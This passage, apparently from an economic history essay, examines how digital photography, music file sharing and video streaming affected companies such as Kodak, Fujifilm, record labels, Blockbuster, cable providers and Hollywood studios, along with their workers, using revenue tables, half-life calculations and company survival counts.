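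Kodak had attempted something similar. By 1991 it owned a drug company and Eastman Chemical, which later became a major producer of chemicals and plastics. But Kodak grew tired of the cost of diversifying, and in 1994 it sold the drug business and spun off Eastman Chemical, just before film declined and it needed them. Fujifilm still had other businesses to build on when film sales fell. Luck and timing surely played a part, along with judgement. In 1994, selling a mediocre drug business to pay off debt and invest in digital photography would have looked sensible.

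Fujifilm also kept selling film. The week after Kodak's bankruptcy, Gabriel DeCosta, a product manager in Fujifilm's film division, told the journalist Amy Davies, in *Fujifilm*, that film was still profitable and that sales were falling more slowly than the company had forecast. He expected at least three or four years before problems began, but said nobody really knew.

Other film manufacturers gave up. AgfaPhoto, which made film under the Agfa name, became insolvent in May 2005, while Agfa-Gevaert carried on in other kinds of imaging. Konica announced in November 2005 that it would cut back film to concentrate on digital cameras, and soon left photography. Canon and Nikon were in a better position because they made cameras and lenses, so they could replace the film with a sensor and keep selling to the same photographers.

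### Phones replace the digital camera

Kodak's success in digital cameras lasted only a few years. The business broke even in 2003 and led the American market in 2004 and 2005. Apple released the first iPhone in 2007, and as phone cameras improved, most people no longer needed a separate camera. Shih writes that smartphones wiped out the market position his division had built.

Phones also ruined Kodak's plan to make money from printing. Kodak had appointed Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as chief executive in 2005 and launched its inkjet printers in 2007, the year the iPhone came out. People with large, sharp phone screens could show and send their pictures without printing them. Kodak had to pay for a new printer business and for closing its film factories at the same time, and it ran out of cash.

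This second replacement, of digital cameras by phones, makes it harder to learn from Kodak. Even if the company had moved perfectly from film to digital cameras, its new market would soon have collapsed. Companies that sold only digital cameras to ordinary consumers lost their market too. A forecast made in 1978, or even in 1999, could have been right about film without predicting that most people would end up using phones instead.

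Kodak came out of bankruptcy in 2013 under its own name. By 2016, when Shih wrote, it was a much smaller company that sold mainly commercial printing products. Its consumer film business belonged to the pension plan of its former British employees.

### Which companies survived

The table covers the five leading makers of film and the two largest specialist camera makers, checked 10 and 15 years after 1999.

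| Company | 2009 | 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak | Independent | Independent | Bankrupt in 2012; emerged much smaller in 2013 |
| Fujifilm | Independent | Independent | Moved into medicines, cosmetics and other products |
| Polaroid | Closed | Closed | Bankrupt in 2001 and 2008; the name lives on under new owners |
| Agfa-Gevaert | Independent | Independent | Left consumer film, which failed as AgfaPhoto in 2005 |
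| Konica | Independent | Independent | Merged with Minolta in 2003, then left photography |
| Canon | Independent | Independent | Switched to digital cameras; also made copiers and printers |
| Nikon | Independent | Independent | Switched to digital cameras |

Six of the seven companies were still independent at both checks. At the rate for the largest British companies, one or two would have disappeared by either date, and at the rate for all listed North American companies, about half would have within ten years. By this measure, digital photography did not harm these companies.

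That conclusion is absurd because Kodak, the most famous corporate failure of the period, counts as a survivor twice. It was independent in 2009, went bankrupt in 2012 and was independent again in 2014. The result is very different for the film business alone. Of the five film makers, Polaroid, AgfaPhoto and Kodak became insolvent and Konica quit the business. Only Fujifilm avoided both in the 13 years after 1999. Konica could also count as absorbed because of the merger, which would reduce the six survivors to five.

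### People who worked with film

Kodak employed more than 145,000 people in the 1980s, Fujifilm 81,000 at its peak and Polaroid 21,000. These totals are a poor guide to how many jobs digital cameras destroyed, because when Kodak sold a business, the workers usually went with it. Sterling had 20,750 employees when it became a division of Kodak in 1988, and they left Kodak's payroll six years later for reasons that had little to do with photography.

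Shih recalls thousands of employees in Kodak's film business whose job was to earn as much as possible from a product they knew was dying, and most knew they lacked the skills for digital products. A few moved to the digital business, but its profits were too thin for it to take on the rest. Senior managers fought over the remaining positions, and some who had worked at Kodak for decades felt entitled to a digital post. In 2003 Kodak merged its consumer digital, professional and film divisions.

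Few other employers needed people who could coat film in the dark, so Kodak's factory workers were more like the theatre musicians of 1929 than the Flash developers. But film took about a decade to disappear, so older workers had a better chance than the musicians of reaching retirement before their jobs ended.

Photo shops lost film-processing work almost as quickly as film sales fell. Scott Sims, who owned Scott's Photo in Rochester, told the Associated Press that around 2001 his shop could process 300 rolls on a good day. By 2011 it processed 8 or 10 rolls on the few days when it processed any, and fewer than one customer in twenty brought in film. That implies a half-life of about two years, close to the national figure for rolls. This is only one shop, in Kodak's home city, but processing work can hardly fall more slowly than film sales.

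The shops could still print digital pictures, and Kodak supplied them with kiosks for this. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor, the kiosks were Kodak's only profitable product that combined film and digital technology. With film, customers had paid to develop the whole roll, but they printed only the digital pictures they chose, and many never printed any.

Photographers kept much more of their skill. Someone who knew how to light a face or choose the moment to shoot could still do so with a digital camera, and Kodak advertised its first professional digital camera as a way to change systems without changing cameras. Newspaper photographers switched early because they could send pictures from the scene. Knowledge of film and darkrooms lost value. By 2011 the first two years of teaching at the Rochester Institute of Technology's photography school were digital, and film was an option for students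 who chose fine art.

Film became more valuable to a few photographers as it grew rarer. Kayce Baker, a marketing director at Fujifilm, said that young wedding and portrait photographers were using it to stand out from competitors who had all gone digital. Fujifilm sold film, so she had an interest in saying this, but scarcity has helped other obsolete crafts in the same way. Using film can't have helped many photographers stand out, because it would no longer be distinctive if everyone used it.

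The greater danger to photographers came from amateurs. They had to pay for every bad picture they took on film, but a digital camera let them take hundreds of pictures at no extra cost and offer the best one for sale online. This hurt photographers who earned part of their living from stock photography, the sale of ready-made pictures to publishers and advertisers. iStockphoto, a website founded in 2000, sold amateurs' work for as little as a dollar a picture, while a traditional agency might charge a hundred dollars or more.

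Getty Images, the leading stock agency, bought iStockphoto for $50 million in 2006. Getty already had a catalogue and customers, so it could sell iStockphoto's cheap pictures alongside its expensive ones. Photographers who had relied on the old prices had no comparable option. Their skill was not obsolete, but customers who needed an ordinary photograph of a handshake or a sunset no longer had to pay a professional for it. Getty would later have to decide whether to sell pictures made by AI alongside its others too.

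## Music after file sharing, 1999 to now: record shops, labels and musicians

The big record labels owned catalogues as desirable as Getty's, but from 1999 anyone with an internet connection could copy their songs for free. Over the next 16 years, American spending on recorded music fell by two-thirds after adjusting for inflation. The best-known record shops failed. Yet in 2026 the largest label, Universal, turned down a $64.4 billion takeover bid (Manfredi, 2026, *Bill Ackman's Pershing Square Looks to Sell UMG Stake*).

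### From Napster to subscriptions

In June 1999, a college student named Shawn Fanning released Napster, which let people copy songs from one another's computers. The labels sued within months, and a court order led Napster to shut down in 2001, but similar programs were already spreading. Few people had a convenient legal way to get songs online until April 2003, when Apple opened its iTunes store and sold songs for 99 cents each.

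The table gives American revenue in billions of dollars. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, values sales at list prices, which can exceed what shoppers paid. Figures up to 2008 come from the RIAA's *Manufacturers' Unit Shipments and Retail Dollar Value* (2009), and later ones from its *2010 Year-End Shipment Statistics*, Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2016 RIAA Shipment and Revenue Statistics* and Bass's *2024 Year-End Revenue Report* (2025). The inflation adjustment uses the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index*.

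| Year | Total | Total in 2024 dollars | CDs | Downloads | Streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.6 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2004 | 12.3 | 20.5 | 11.4 | 0.2 | n/a |
| 2008 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 2010 | 6.9 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 2015 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2016 | 7.7 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 14.9 |

Total revenue peaked in 1999. It stayed close to $7 billion from 2010 to 2015 and, adjusted for inflation, was lowest in 2015. Wholesale revenue, the part that reaches the labels, turned up sooner and grew every year from 2011 to 2014, according to Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2014 RIAA Music Industry Shipment and Revenue Statistics*.

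The 2024 total was a record in current dollars but 36% below the 1999 peak after adjusting for inflation. The RIAA has since stopped publishing retail values. Its *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) puts wholesale revenue at $11.5 billion, up 3.1% from 2024. If retail revenue grew at the same rate, the gap with 1999 hardly narrowed.

Downloads were a large business for only about a decade, though they were the obvious replacement for the CD. Sales peaked in 2012 at $2.9 billion, or 43% of recorded-music revenue, and then fell with a half-life of under four years. Ringtones were a large business for even less time. In 2007 Americans spent more on ringtones and other music for phones ($881 million) than on single-song downloads ($802 million). By 2024 ringtones brought in less than $6 million.

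Subscriptions replaced downloads, although Steve Jobs, who was selling downloads, had told *Rolling Stone* in December 2003 that the subscription model was bankrupt. Spotify reached the United States in 2011. Streaming grew from 9% of US recorded-music revenue that year to 51% in 2016. Paid subscriptions rose from 1.8 million to 22.6 million over the same period, and reached 106.5 million by 2025.

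The speed of adoption therefore depends on which product one counts. All digital formats together passed half of revenue in 2011, 12 years after Napster, while streaming went from under a tenth of revenue to a majority in five years. Both figures measure spending, which moved to digital later than listening did because file sharing reduced sales without adding digital revenue.

### How fast the CD declined

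CD revenue peaked at $13.2 billion in 2000, a year after Napster appeared, and had fallen to $541 million by 2024:

half-life = 24 × ln 2 / ln(13,214.5 / 541.1) ≈ 5.2 years

That is slower than the decline of photographic film, but the average again conceals a sudden drop.

| Period | Half-life of CD revenue |
|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 19 years |
| 2004–2010 | 3.4 years |
| 2010–2016 | 3.9 years |
| 2016–2024 | 7.2 years |

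CD revenue fell 70% between 2004 and 2010, partly because of the recession. It had risen in 2004, so a label executive could reasonably have thought then that the worst was over. The remaining buyers have been slower to give up CDs. In the first half of 2026, CD revenue rose 58.6% to $171 million at wholesale, according to the RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026), though that was less than a third of vinyl revenue.

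Piracy explains only part of the fall in music revenue. Between 1999 and 2008 the number of music items Americans bought, counting each song or ringtone as one, rose 60%, while revenue fell 42%. A CD had cost about $14, and someone who wanted one song from it could now buy it for 99 cents. Albums were bundles, like newspapers, and legal downloads broke them up just as file sharing did.

### Record shops

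Record shops were losing customers well before Napster. Their share of American spending on recordings fell from 69.8% in 1990 to 42.4% in 2000, according to consumer surveys in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Recording Media* (2008). Most of the lost business went to other kinds of store, whose share more than doubled. Record shops' share was 35.4% in 2006, but the survey probably changed its method in 2005, when other stores' share dropped by 22 points.

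Applying those shares to total revenue gives a rough estimate of record shops' sales, about $6.1 billion in 2000 and a little over $4 billion in 2006. That fall was enough to bankrupt Tower Records, an American chain known for enormous shops with deep stocks. It filed in 2004 and again in 2006, and a liquidator closed its American shops by the end of that year. Americans still spent $9.4 billion on CDs in 2006, 71% of the peak. A shop paying rent on a big building can fail long before people stop buying its product, particularly if supermarkets sell the same discs for less.

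The British chain HMV became insolvent in January 2013. The restructuring firm Hilco bought it and kept many of the shops open, but HMV failed again in 2018. A Canadian retailer then took it over and still runs it.

These chains offered a place to find discs. They owned none of the music, and neither Apple nor Spotify needed their shops. In Teece's terms, their complementary assets were specialized to a product that was disappearing.

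### Why the labels recovered

The labels' catalogues did little to protect their revenue while people could copy the music free, but they gave the labels a strong bargaining position once someone wanted to build a legal service. Subscribers expect to find nearly all music on a service, so Spotify could not bargain by threatening to do without one label, as a shop might with one of two brands of film.

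The labels used this position to take a stake in Spotify. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought* describes a filing from December 2008 in which the four big labels and Merlin, an agency for independent labels, received 18% of the company for €8,804.40. Sony BMG got 6%, Universal 5%, Warner 4%, EMI 2% and Merlin 1%. Later investors diluted these stakes by about half, but they were worth around $2.6 billion when Spotify listed its shares in 2018. Sony sold half of its shares that year for about $750 million, and Warner sold three-quarters of its shares for about $400 million.

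The licensing terms were also good for the labels. In 2015 The Verge published a contract that Sony and Spotify had signed in 2011. According to Generator's *Sonygate as Spotify Contract Leaks*, Spotify agreed to advance Sony $25 million over two years and $17.5 million for an optional third. Spotify could deduct the advances from later royalties, so they worked as a guaranteed minimum, and Spotify bore the risk that few people would subscribe. Sony was also due 60% of gross revenue, presumably in proportion to its share of listening, since Spotify could not have paid several labels 60% each.

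Sony received $9 million of free advertising on the service, according to The Music Network. If a rival label negotiated a bigger advance, Sony's would rise as well. Regulators worried about such matching clauses, and Universal had to give them up in Europe for ten years after it bought EMI in 2012.

### Which companies survived

Universal's owner bought PolyGram in 1998, just before Napster, which reduced the big labels from six to five. The labels were therefore already merging before file sharing became a reason to merge. The table covers the five remaining labels and the two record-shop chains.

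| Company | 2009 | 2014 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Independent | Independent | Bought EMI's recorded music business in 2012 |
| Sony | Independent | Independent | Merged with BMG in 2004; bought out its partner in 2008 |
| Warner | Independent | Independent | Sold to investors in 2004 and again in 2011 |
| EMI | Independent | Absorbed | Private equity purchase in 2007; its bank took over in 2011 |
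| BMG | Absorbed | Absorbed | Became part of Sony |
| Tower Records | Closed | Closed | Bankrupt in 2004 and 2006 |
| HMV | Independent | Absorbed | Insolvent in 2013; new owner kept many shops |

One of the five major labels had disappeared by 2009, and two had by 2014. If they had disappeared at the same rate as the largest British companies, about one would have gone by either date. The count treats Warner, and EMI in 2009, as independent because the investors who bought them ran them as separate companies. Counting those purchases as disappearances would leave only Universal and Sony. Neither chain survived to 2014 as a separate company, but two famous failures can't give a survival rate for record shops in general.

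EMI was the only one of the five major labels that its creditors took over. A private equity firm had borrowed heavily to buy it in 2007, and EMI's revenue then fell too fast to support the debt. Paramount and RKO got into trouble in much the same way in the early 1930s.

Copyright and record labels survived file sharing, though some people expected the whole system to collapse. In June 2002, when CD revenue had barely dipped, David Bowie told the *New York Times* that he was confident copyright would no longer exist in ten years, and he wondered why he would want to be on a label at all. He also predicted, correctly, that music would become like running water or electricity. But copyright still existed in 2012, when Universal was buying EMI, and streaming services now pay the labels for the music they supply. Universal's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was €3.3 billion, up 10.5% in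 a year, partly because of an acquisition, according to Universal Music Group (2026). The labels have also begun to license their recordings to AI companies.

### Did streaming replace sales or piracy?

Streaming replaced some sales of downloads and physical formats, but it also brought in new revenue. In 2016 streaming revenue grew by $1.6 billion, while downloads and physical formats lost about $0.8 billion combined. Much of the difference probably came from people who had been paying little or nothing, although these figures don't distinguish former pirates from people who had stopped buying CDs.

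In 2015, the economists Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel estimated that every 137 extra plays on Spotify displaced one track sale, and that Spotify also reduced piracy. At the prices of the time, 137 plays brought in about 96 cents and a track sale about 82 cents, so streaming left the labels' revenue roughly unchanged. Revenue has grown a great deal since, which suggests that the estimate was too pessimistic for later years, when far more people paid for subscriptions. Piracy continues, however. In a survey by the research firm MusicWatch, about 14 million Americans admitted to copying files from streams in 2024.

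### Whether the music got worse

The labels warned that if they couldn't earn back the cost of making records, there would be fewer good ones. One way Waldfogel tested this, which he explains in Digitopoly's *Is the Sky Falling?* (2011), was to count the albums from each year on critics' retrospective lists, such as *Rolling Stone*'s 500 best albums. Albums from every year have to meet the same standard to make a list, so the counts give an index of how much high-quality music came out each year.

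His other two indices use sales and radio airplay. Songs lose listeners as they age, so he compared songs of the same age. If three-year-old songs normally get 5% of airplay, but the songs of 2003 got 6% in 2006, then the songs of 2003 were better than usual, at least according to the people choosing what to play.

In Waldfogel (2012), *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, the critics' index shows no decline in the quality of new music after 1999, and the sales and airplay indices suggest a rise. Waldfogel's earlier paper, *Bye, Bye, Miss American Pie?*, compares the number of acclaimed new albums since Napster with the level and trend since 1960, and finds no evidence that file sharing reduced the supply of new music or new artists. Waldfogel attributes this to much cheaper recording and distribution, and to independent labels taking on more of the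 work.

Critics may favour the music of their own youth, and download stores made old songs easier to buy, which could distort the sales index. But these biases would mostly make recent music look worse, so they don't obviously threaten the result. A bigger limitation is that the studies cover only about the first decade after Napster and measure what listeners got, not whether the people who made the music earned a living.

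### What musicians earned

Musicians probably received little of the money in the Sony contract, since labels typically kept such advances, as Engadget's *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015) reports. Sony did promise its artists a share of its net gain from selling Spotify stock.

The clearest gain for performers came from digital radio. Services such as SiriusXM pay royalties through SoundExchange, and American law gives performers half. The royalties rose from $82 million in 2008 to $1.05 billion in 2024. The performers' half is about 3% of all recorded-music revenue. Musicians' share of most other revenue depends on their contracts.

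Most working musicians never relied much on records. In a 2018 survey of 1,227 American musicians by the Music Industry Research Association, the typical respondent earned a little over $20,000 a year from music, and about three in five said that it did not cover their living expenses. Live performance was the most common source of income, followed by teaching. One survey can't show whether musicians were worse off than in 1999, but it suggests why the collapse of CD sales hurt them less than recorded sound had hurt cinema orchestras. File sharing took revenue from recordings, but people who wanted live music still had to hire musicians.

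## Streaming video, 2007 to now: rental shops, cable television and the studios

The record labels let Spotify build the streaming service and took a share of it. Most of the Hollywood studios wanted their own services, which cost them far more. By then streaming had already affected video rental chains and cable and satellite companies. The big rental chains were gone by 2014. Cable and satellite companies had roughly as many television subscribers in 2016 as in 2007, then lost more than half of them over the next ten years.

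### Blockbuster and the rental shops

At its peak in 2004 Blockbuster had about 9,100 shops, 84,300 employees and revenue of about $6 billion. Netflix, which sent DVDs to customers by post for a monthly fee, had fewer than three million subscribers. In 2000 its founders had offered to sell it to Blockbuster for $50 million, and Blockbuster had turned them down.

Blockbuster responded late, opening its own DVD-by-post service in 2004 and dropping most late fees in 2005. John Antioco, then its chief executive, later estimated that each decision cost about $200 million. From November 2006, postal customers could also swap their discs for free in a shop, which Netflix could not match. Netflix lost subscribers for the first time in the second quarter of 2007.

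But the free swaps were expensive. Antioco, who had also quarrelled over his pay with Carl Icahn, an activist investor on the board, left in 2007. His successor raised the price of the postal service and focused on the shops again.

Blockbuster's revenue fell to about $4 billion in 2009, at a rate that would halve it in eight to nine years. This was slower than the decline of photographic film, but Blockbuster had to pay rent on thousands of shops and had heavy debts, partly because it had borrowed to pay a special dividend of about $900 million when it separated from its parent, Viacom, in 2004. It filed for bankruptcy in September 2010. The satellite company Dish bought it the next year for about $320 million and closed the last 300 or so company-owned shops by January 2014. Movie Gallery, the second-largest chain, liquidated in 2010.

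Streaming probably did less of the damage to rental shops than people remember. Most of Netflix's early growth came from mailing DVDs, Redbox machines rented them for a dollar a night, and supermarkets sold them cheaply. Blockbuster filed for bankruptcy in 2010, three years after Netflix began streaming but twelve years after it began renting DVDs.

### Cable and satellite subscribers

Pay television in the United States peaked at around 100 million homes in the early 2010s. The figures below, in millions, are calculated from the research firm MoffettNathanson's totals and losses, as reported by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station. Internet bundles are services such as YouTube TV that sell much the same channels without a cable box or dish.

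| First quarter | Cable, satellite and phone companies | Including internet bundles |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 98.0 | n/a |
| 2020 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| 2025 | 45.3 | n/a |
| 2026 | 40.9 | 62.2 |

For the older companies, the ten years from 2016 give:

half-life = 10 × ln 2 / ln(98.0 / 40.9) ≈ 7.9 years

The half-life of cable, satellite and phone-company television was 6.2 years measured from 2020 and about 11 years measured from the peak. If internet bundles count as pay television, the half-life since 2020 was 11.4 years. S&P Global's *Cutting the traditional TV cord* (2026) reported that 47% of people without cable, satellite or phone-company television subscribed to an internet bundle in a February 2026 survey. A channel could therefore regain a viewer who had cancelled Comcast if that person subscribed to Google's internet bundle.

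The decline in pay television has slowed. The research firm Madison & Wall put the total at about 64 million homes in the second quarter of 2026, or 47% of households. That was 4.1% lower than a year earlier, compared with an annual fall of almost 7% at the end of 2024, according to MediaPost's *Trad Pay TV Declines Again*. In the third quarter of 2025 the industry gained 303,000 subscribers, its first gain since 2017, according to TV Technology's *Analyst*. MoffettNathanson attributed the gain to the start of the football season. Losses returned the following quarter. The industry gained nearly as many subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, but Jacobson (2026), in *The MVPD Winners Of 2026*, reports a huge gap between two winners, Spectrum and YouTube TV, and everybody else.

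Television revenue has sometimes grown even as subscribers left. *Cord-cutting continues to erode ESPN's subscriber base* (Keys, 2026) reports from Disney's filings that the sports network ESPN reached 54 million homes in late 2026, down from 61 million a year earlier and nearly 100 million in 2011. Yet revenue at Disney's sports division rose 16% in the latest quarter and its operating income rose 53%, though some of that growth probably came from the NFL Network, which ESPN had recently acquired. Americans' total spending on video grew 2.5% in the second quarter of 2026, to just under $40 billion, largely because the streaming services raised their prices.

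Cable companies' wires also carry the internet, so a household that dropped cable television for Netflix often kept paying the same company for broadband. Satellite companies had no comparable second product. AT&T paid about $49 billion for the satellite company DirecTV in 2015 and took on its debts, and a 2021 deal valued the business at about $16 billion.

Broadband no longer protects the cable companies as well as it did. Charter, which trades as Spectrum, took over Cox in August 2026. It lost 233,000 internet customers in the third quarter and cut the stated value of its franchises by $6.33 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Charter Communications Q3 2026* (2026). Neenan (2026) reports in *Spectrum Down 233K Broadband Subscribers, Announces ‘New Operating Model’ to Address Losses* that Optimum was negotiating in November to avoid bankruptcy. Competition for internet customers and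 heavy borrowing, rather than streaming, explain much of this trouble.

### What Americans watch

Since 2021 the audience-measurement company Nielsen has published The Gauge, a monthly estimate of how Americans divide their television time among streaming, cable, broadcast and other uses, such as video games.

| Month | Streaming | Cable | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 26% | 39% | 25% |
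| May 2025 | 44.8% | 24.1% | 20.1% |
| May 2026 | 48.6% | 19.2% | 20.4% |
| August 2026 | 49.6% | 18.9% | 17.5% |

Between May 2021 and May 2026, cable's share of viewing fell with a half-life of about 4.9 years. That was faster than the fall in subscriptions, presumably because many households that still paid for cable watched less of it.

Streaming still accounted for just under half of viewing in 2026, 19 years after the start year. On that measure, it is by far the slowest of these transitions, although about half of American homes subscribed to at least one streaming service by 2016. Households could add Netflix for a few dollars a month without giving anything up, and many kept cable for live sport and news.

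Streaming's share of viewing rose in August even though time spent streaming fell by 3.2%, because total viewing fell by 4.4% (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). Nielsen is also about to change its method, which will make later months hard to compare with earlier ones. An opinion column, MediaPost's *Why Nielsen Keeps Publishing 'The Gouge'* (2026), accuses the company of exaggerating streaming's lead with figures it knew were wrong. The overall trend is not in serious doubt, since the subscriber counts come from different sources and also show cable shrinking.

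### What the studios spent

Netflix at first paid the studios for old films and programmes, and the studios welcomed the income. By 2017 Disney had decided that it was helping a competitor, and it gave up about $150 million a year in licence income to keep its films for its own service. Disney+ opened in November 2019 at $6.99 a month. HBO Max and Peacock followed in 2020 and Paramount+ in 2021.

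The owners charged little and spent heavily on new programmes to attract subscribers. Their losses peaked around 2022.

| Owner | Streaming loss in 2022 | First full year of profit |
|---|---|---|
| Disney | $4.0 billion | 2024 |
| Comcast (Peacock) | $2.5 billion | None by 2025 |
| Paramount | $1.8 billion | 2025 |
| Warner Bros. Discovery | $1.6 billion | 2023 |

Disney's figures are for financial years that end in September or October. Warner's recovery looks quick partly because the company counted HBO's cable channel in the same division.

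Together the four lost almost $10 billion in one year, about as much as Netflix's operating profit in 2024. In April 2022 Netflix reported a small loss of subscribers, its shares fell 35% in a day, and investors began to ask every service for profits. The services' owners raised prices, added advertising and ordered fewer programmes. By October 2025 Disney+ without advertising cost $18.99 a month.

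The losses came while the studios' older business was shrinking. In August 2024 Warner Bros. Discovery wrote down the value of its television networks by $9.1 billion, and Paramount wrote down its own by about $6 billion the same week. In the last quarter of 2025, Paramount+ revenue grew 17%, but Paramount's total revenue grew only 2% because advertising on its television channels fell 10%, according to eMarketer's *Paramount’s Q4 streaming gains can’t fully mask linear weakness*.

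Netflix still led on every key measure in November 2026, even after rivals had reached profit, according to *How the Streamers Stack Up in Subscribers, Revenue and Profits* (Manfredi, 2026). Peacock had 48 million subscribers in the third quarter, the same as in the second, according to *Peacock Maintained 48 Million Subscribers in Q3 2026, Despite Price Hike* (Finn, 2026).

### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

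AT&T bought Warner's parent, Time Warner, in 2018 and merged it with the cable company Discovery in 2022, which left the new company with large debts. In December 2025 Warner's board agreed to sell the studio and HBO's streaming business to Netflix.

Paramount, which David Ellison's company Skydance had bought for $8 billion months earlier, answered with a hostile bid for all of Warner Bros. Discovery. Netflix withdrew after Paramount raised its offer to $31 a share, and Paramount and Warner signed an agreement in late February 2026. The Justice Department declined to intervene. Twelve state attorneys general and the Writers Guild of America fought the deal (Manfredi, 2026, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*), and the states settled in September. The takeover closed on 6 October 2026 for $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt (Grantham-Philips, 2026,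 *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*). The combined company is called Skydance.

Comcast, by contrast, has spun off most of its cable channels as a separate company, Versant. Fox proposed in 2026 to buy Roku, which makes streaming devices and runs a free channel.

### Which companies survived

The table covers the two largest rental chains, the six largest cable and satellite companies and the six major studios of 2007.

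| Company | 2017 | 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | Closed | Closed | Bankrupt in 2010; Dish closed the shops |
| Movie Gallery | Closed | Closed | Bankrupt in 2007 and 2010 |
| Comcast | Independent | Independent | Bought NBC and Universal |
| DirecTV | Absorbed | Absorbed | Sold to AT&T in 2015 |
| Dish | Independent | Independent | Merged with its sister company EchoStar in 2023 |
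| Time Warner Cable | Absorbed | Absorbed | Sold to Charter in 2016 |
| Cox | Independent | Independent | Taken over by Charter in 2026 |
| Charter | Independent | Independent | Bankrupt in 2009; emerged the same year |
| Disney | Independent | Independent | Bought most of Fox in 2019 |
| Warner Bros. | Independent | Absorbed | AT&T, then Discovery, then Paramount |
| Universal | Absorbed | Absorbed | Comcast took control in 2011 |
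| Fox | Independent | Absorbed | Sold its studio to Disney in 2019 |
| Paramount | Independent | Independent | Sold to Skydance in 2025 |
| Sony | Independent | Independent | Same owner throughout |

Five of the 14 companies were no longer independent by 2017, and seven by 2022. That is more than the rate for the largest British companies implies (two or three by 2017 and about four by 2022), but fewer than the rate for all listed North American companies implies (seven and nine).

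The studios did no better on this count than the cable and satellite companies. Four of those six companies were independent at both checks, while the number of independent studios fell from five to three. By December 2026 only two studios, Disney and Sony, had the same owner as in 2007. So when people say the studios came through streaming well, they can't mean survival as a company.

### Why the studios were worth more than their distributors

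Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, who study digital markets at Carnegie Mellon University, asked a studio executive in 2015 whether Netflix, Amazon and Google worried him. He replied that the same six studios had dominated the business for 100 years. This was wrong, because RKO had closed and Columbia had been a minor company in 1930, but it was a common view.

Smith (2021), in *Lessons From Hollywood's Digital Transformation*, explains why the executive should have worried. The studios' power had rested on three scarce things: the money and equipment to make films, the channels that carried them, and copyright. Digital technology made all three less scarce, as cheap tools let more people make video, the internet could carry any amount of it, and piracy weakened copyright. Customers' attention became the scarce resource, and Netflix, Amazon and YouTube knew what each customer watched, while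 the studios did not.

In Smith's account, the studios survived because they stopped defending DVDs, cinema seats and prime-time advertising, and went back to making great entertainment and getting it to the right audience. On this reading, their lasting asset was the ability to make work that many people want to see. Rental shops and satellite companies had no comparable asset, since customers could get the same films elsewhere.

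The fight over Warner is good evidence that studios kept their value better than cable networks did. Netflix's proposed $83 billion purchase included the studio and HBO but not the cable networks, according to StreamTV Insider's *In Q3 pay TV subscribers grew for the first time since 2017*. Warner's shares had traded below $8 in the summer of 2024, and the bidding raised the price to $31. Sony is further evidence. It launched no general streaming service, sold its films and programmes to companies that had one, and avoided the billions in losses that came with running one.

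Sony's case also weakens the other half of Smith's argument, that the studios' new services deserve much of the credit. He wrote in December 2021, just before the worst losses. Disney's service became a good business, but a studio could do well without one by licensing its work to others.

Viewing figures are evidence against the idea that studios are uniquely able to make popular work. In August 2026 YouTube had 15.8% of American television viewing, excluding live channels on YouTube TV, while the streaming services of Disney, Paramount, Peacock and Warner had 10.1% combined. Most of what people watch on YouTube comes from outside the studios, and Netflix became a large producer without buying a studio. Studios with famous catalogues remained valuable to buyers, which kept their names in use but did much less to keep the companies that owned them independent.

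### Writers, actors and crews

Streaming changed how writers and actors earned their living even as it created more work. A network drama traditionally ran about 22 episodes a season, while streaming series often had eight or ten. According to the Writers Guild, the median staff writer on a network show worked 29 weeks for about $132,000, while a staff writer on a streaming show worked 20 weeks for about $90,000. Weekly pay was almost the same, at about $4,500, so the streaming writer earned less because the job was shorter.

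Streaming also changed residuals, the payments that writers and actors receive when their work is shown again. Each broadcast rerun had earned them another payment, so a hit could support them between jobs. Streaming services paid fixed amounts regardless of how many people watched.

These were the main grievances in the 2023 strikes. The writers struck for 148 days from 2 May, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118 days from 14 July. The writers won minimum staffing for most series and a bonus for any streaming programme that at least a fifth of a service's domestic subscribers watch within 90 days. The actors won a similar bonus, part of which goes into a fund shared with performers on less successful shows. Both contracts also limited the studios' use of AI. The Writers Guild valued its whole contract at $233 million a year, compared with $86 million for the studios' offer before the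 strike. Only hits earn the bonuses, so they don't restore the old income of a writer whose show had a modest audience.

After the strikes there was much less work to return to. The Guild counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than the season before. Employment in film and sound recording in Los Angeles County fell from about 142,000 at the end of 2022 to about 100,000 two years later. FilmLA, which issues the area's filming permits, recorded these days of location shooting:

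| Year | Shooting days |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 36,800 |
| 2023 | 24,900 |
| 2024 | 23,500 |
| 2025 | 19,700 |

The strikes explain much of the drop in 2023, but they can't explain why shooting kept falling for two years after they ended.

Streaming had caused the earlier boom in television production. The number of scripted series on American television rose from 216 in 2010 to about 600 in 2022, by the cable channel FX's count, as streaming services tried to outspend one another to win subscribers. The count fell to 516 in 2023, still more than twice the 2010 figure. Much of the work that disappeared after 2022 had therefore existed only because companies were willing to lose money on streaming.

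Timing helps separate the two effects. According to the Guild, the median weekly pay of writer-producers fell by 23% after inflation in the decade before the strikes, when the number of series was at or near a record. Because that fall came before the boom ended, shorter seasons and weaker bargaining over streaming pay are likelier causes. The Guild published the figure while preparing to negotiate, and the boom also brought in less experienced writers, which may have lowered the median. The later job losses came mainly from the end of the boom, and the strikes and competition from other places added to them.

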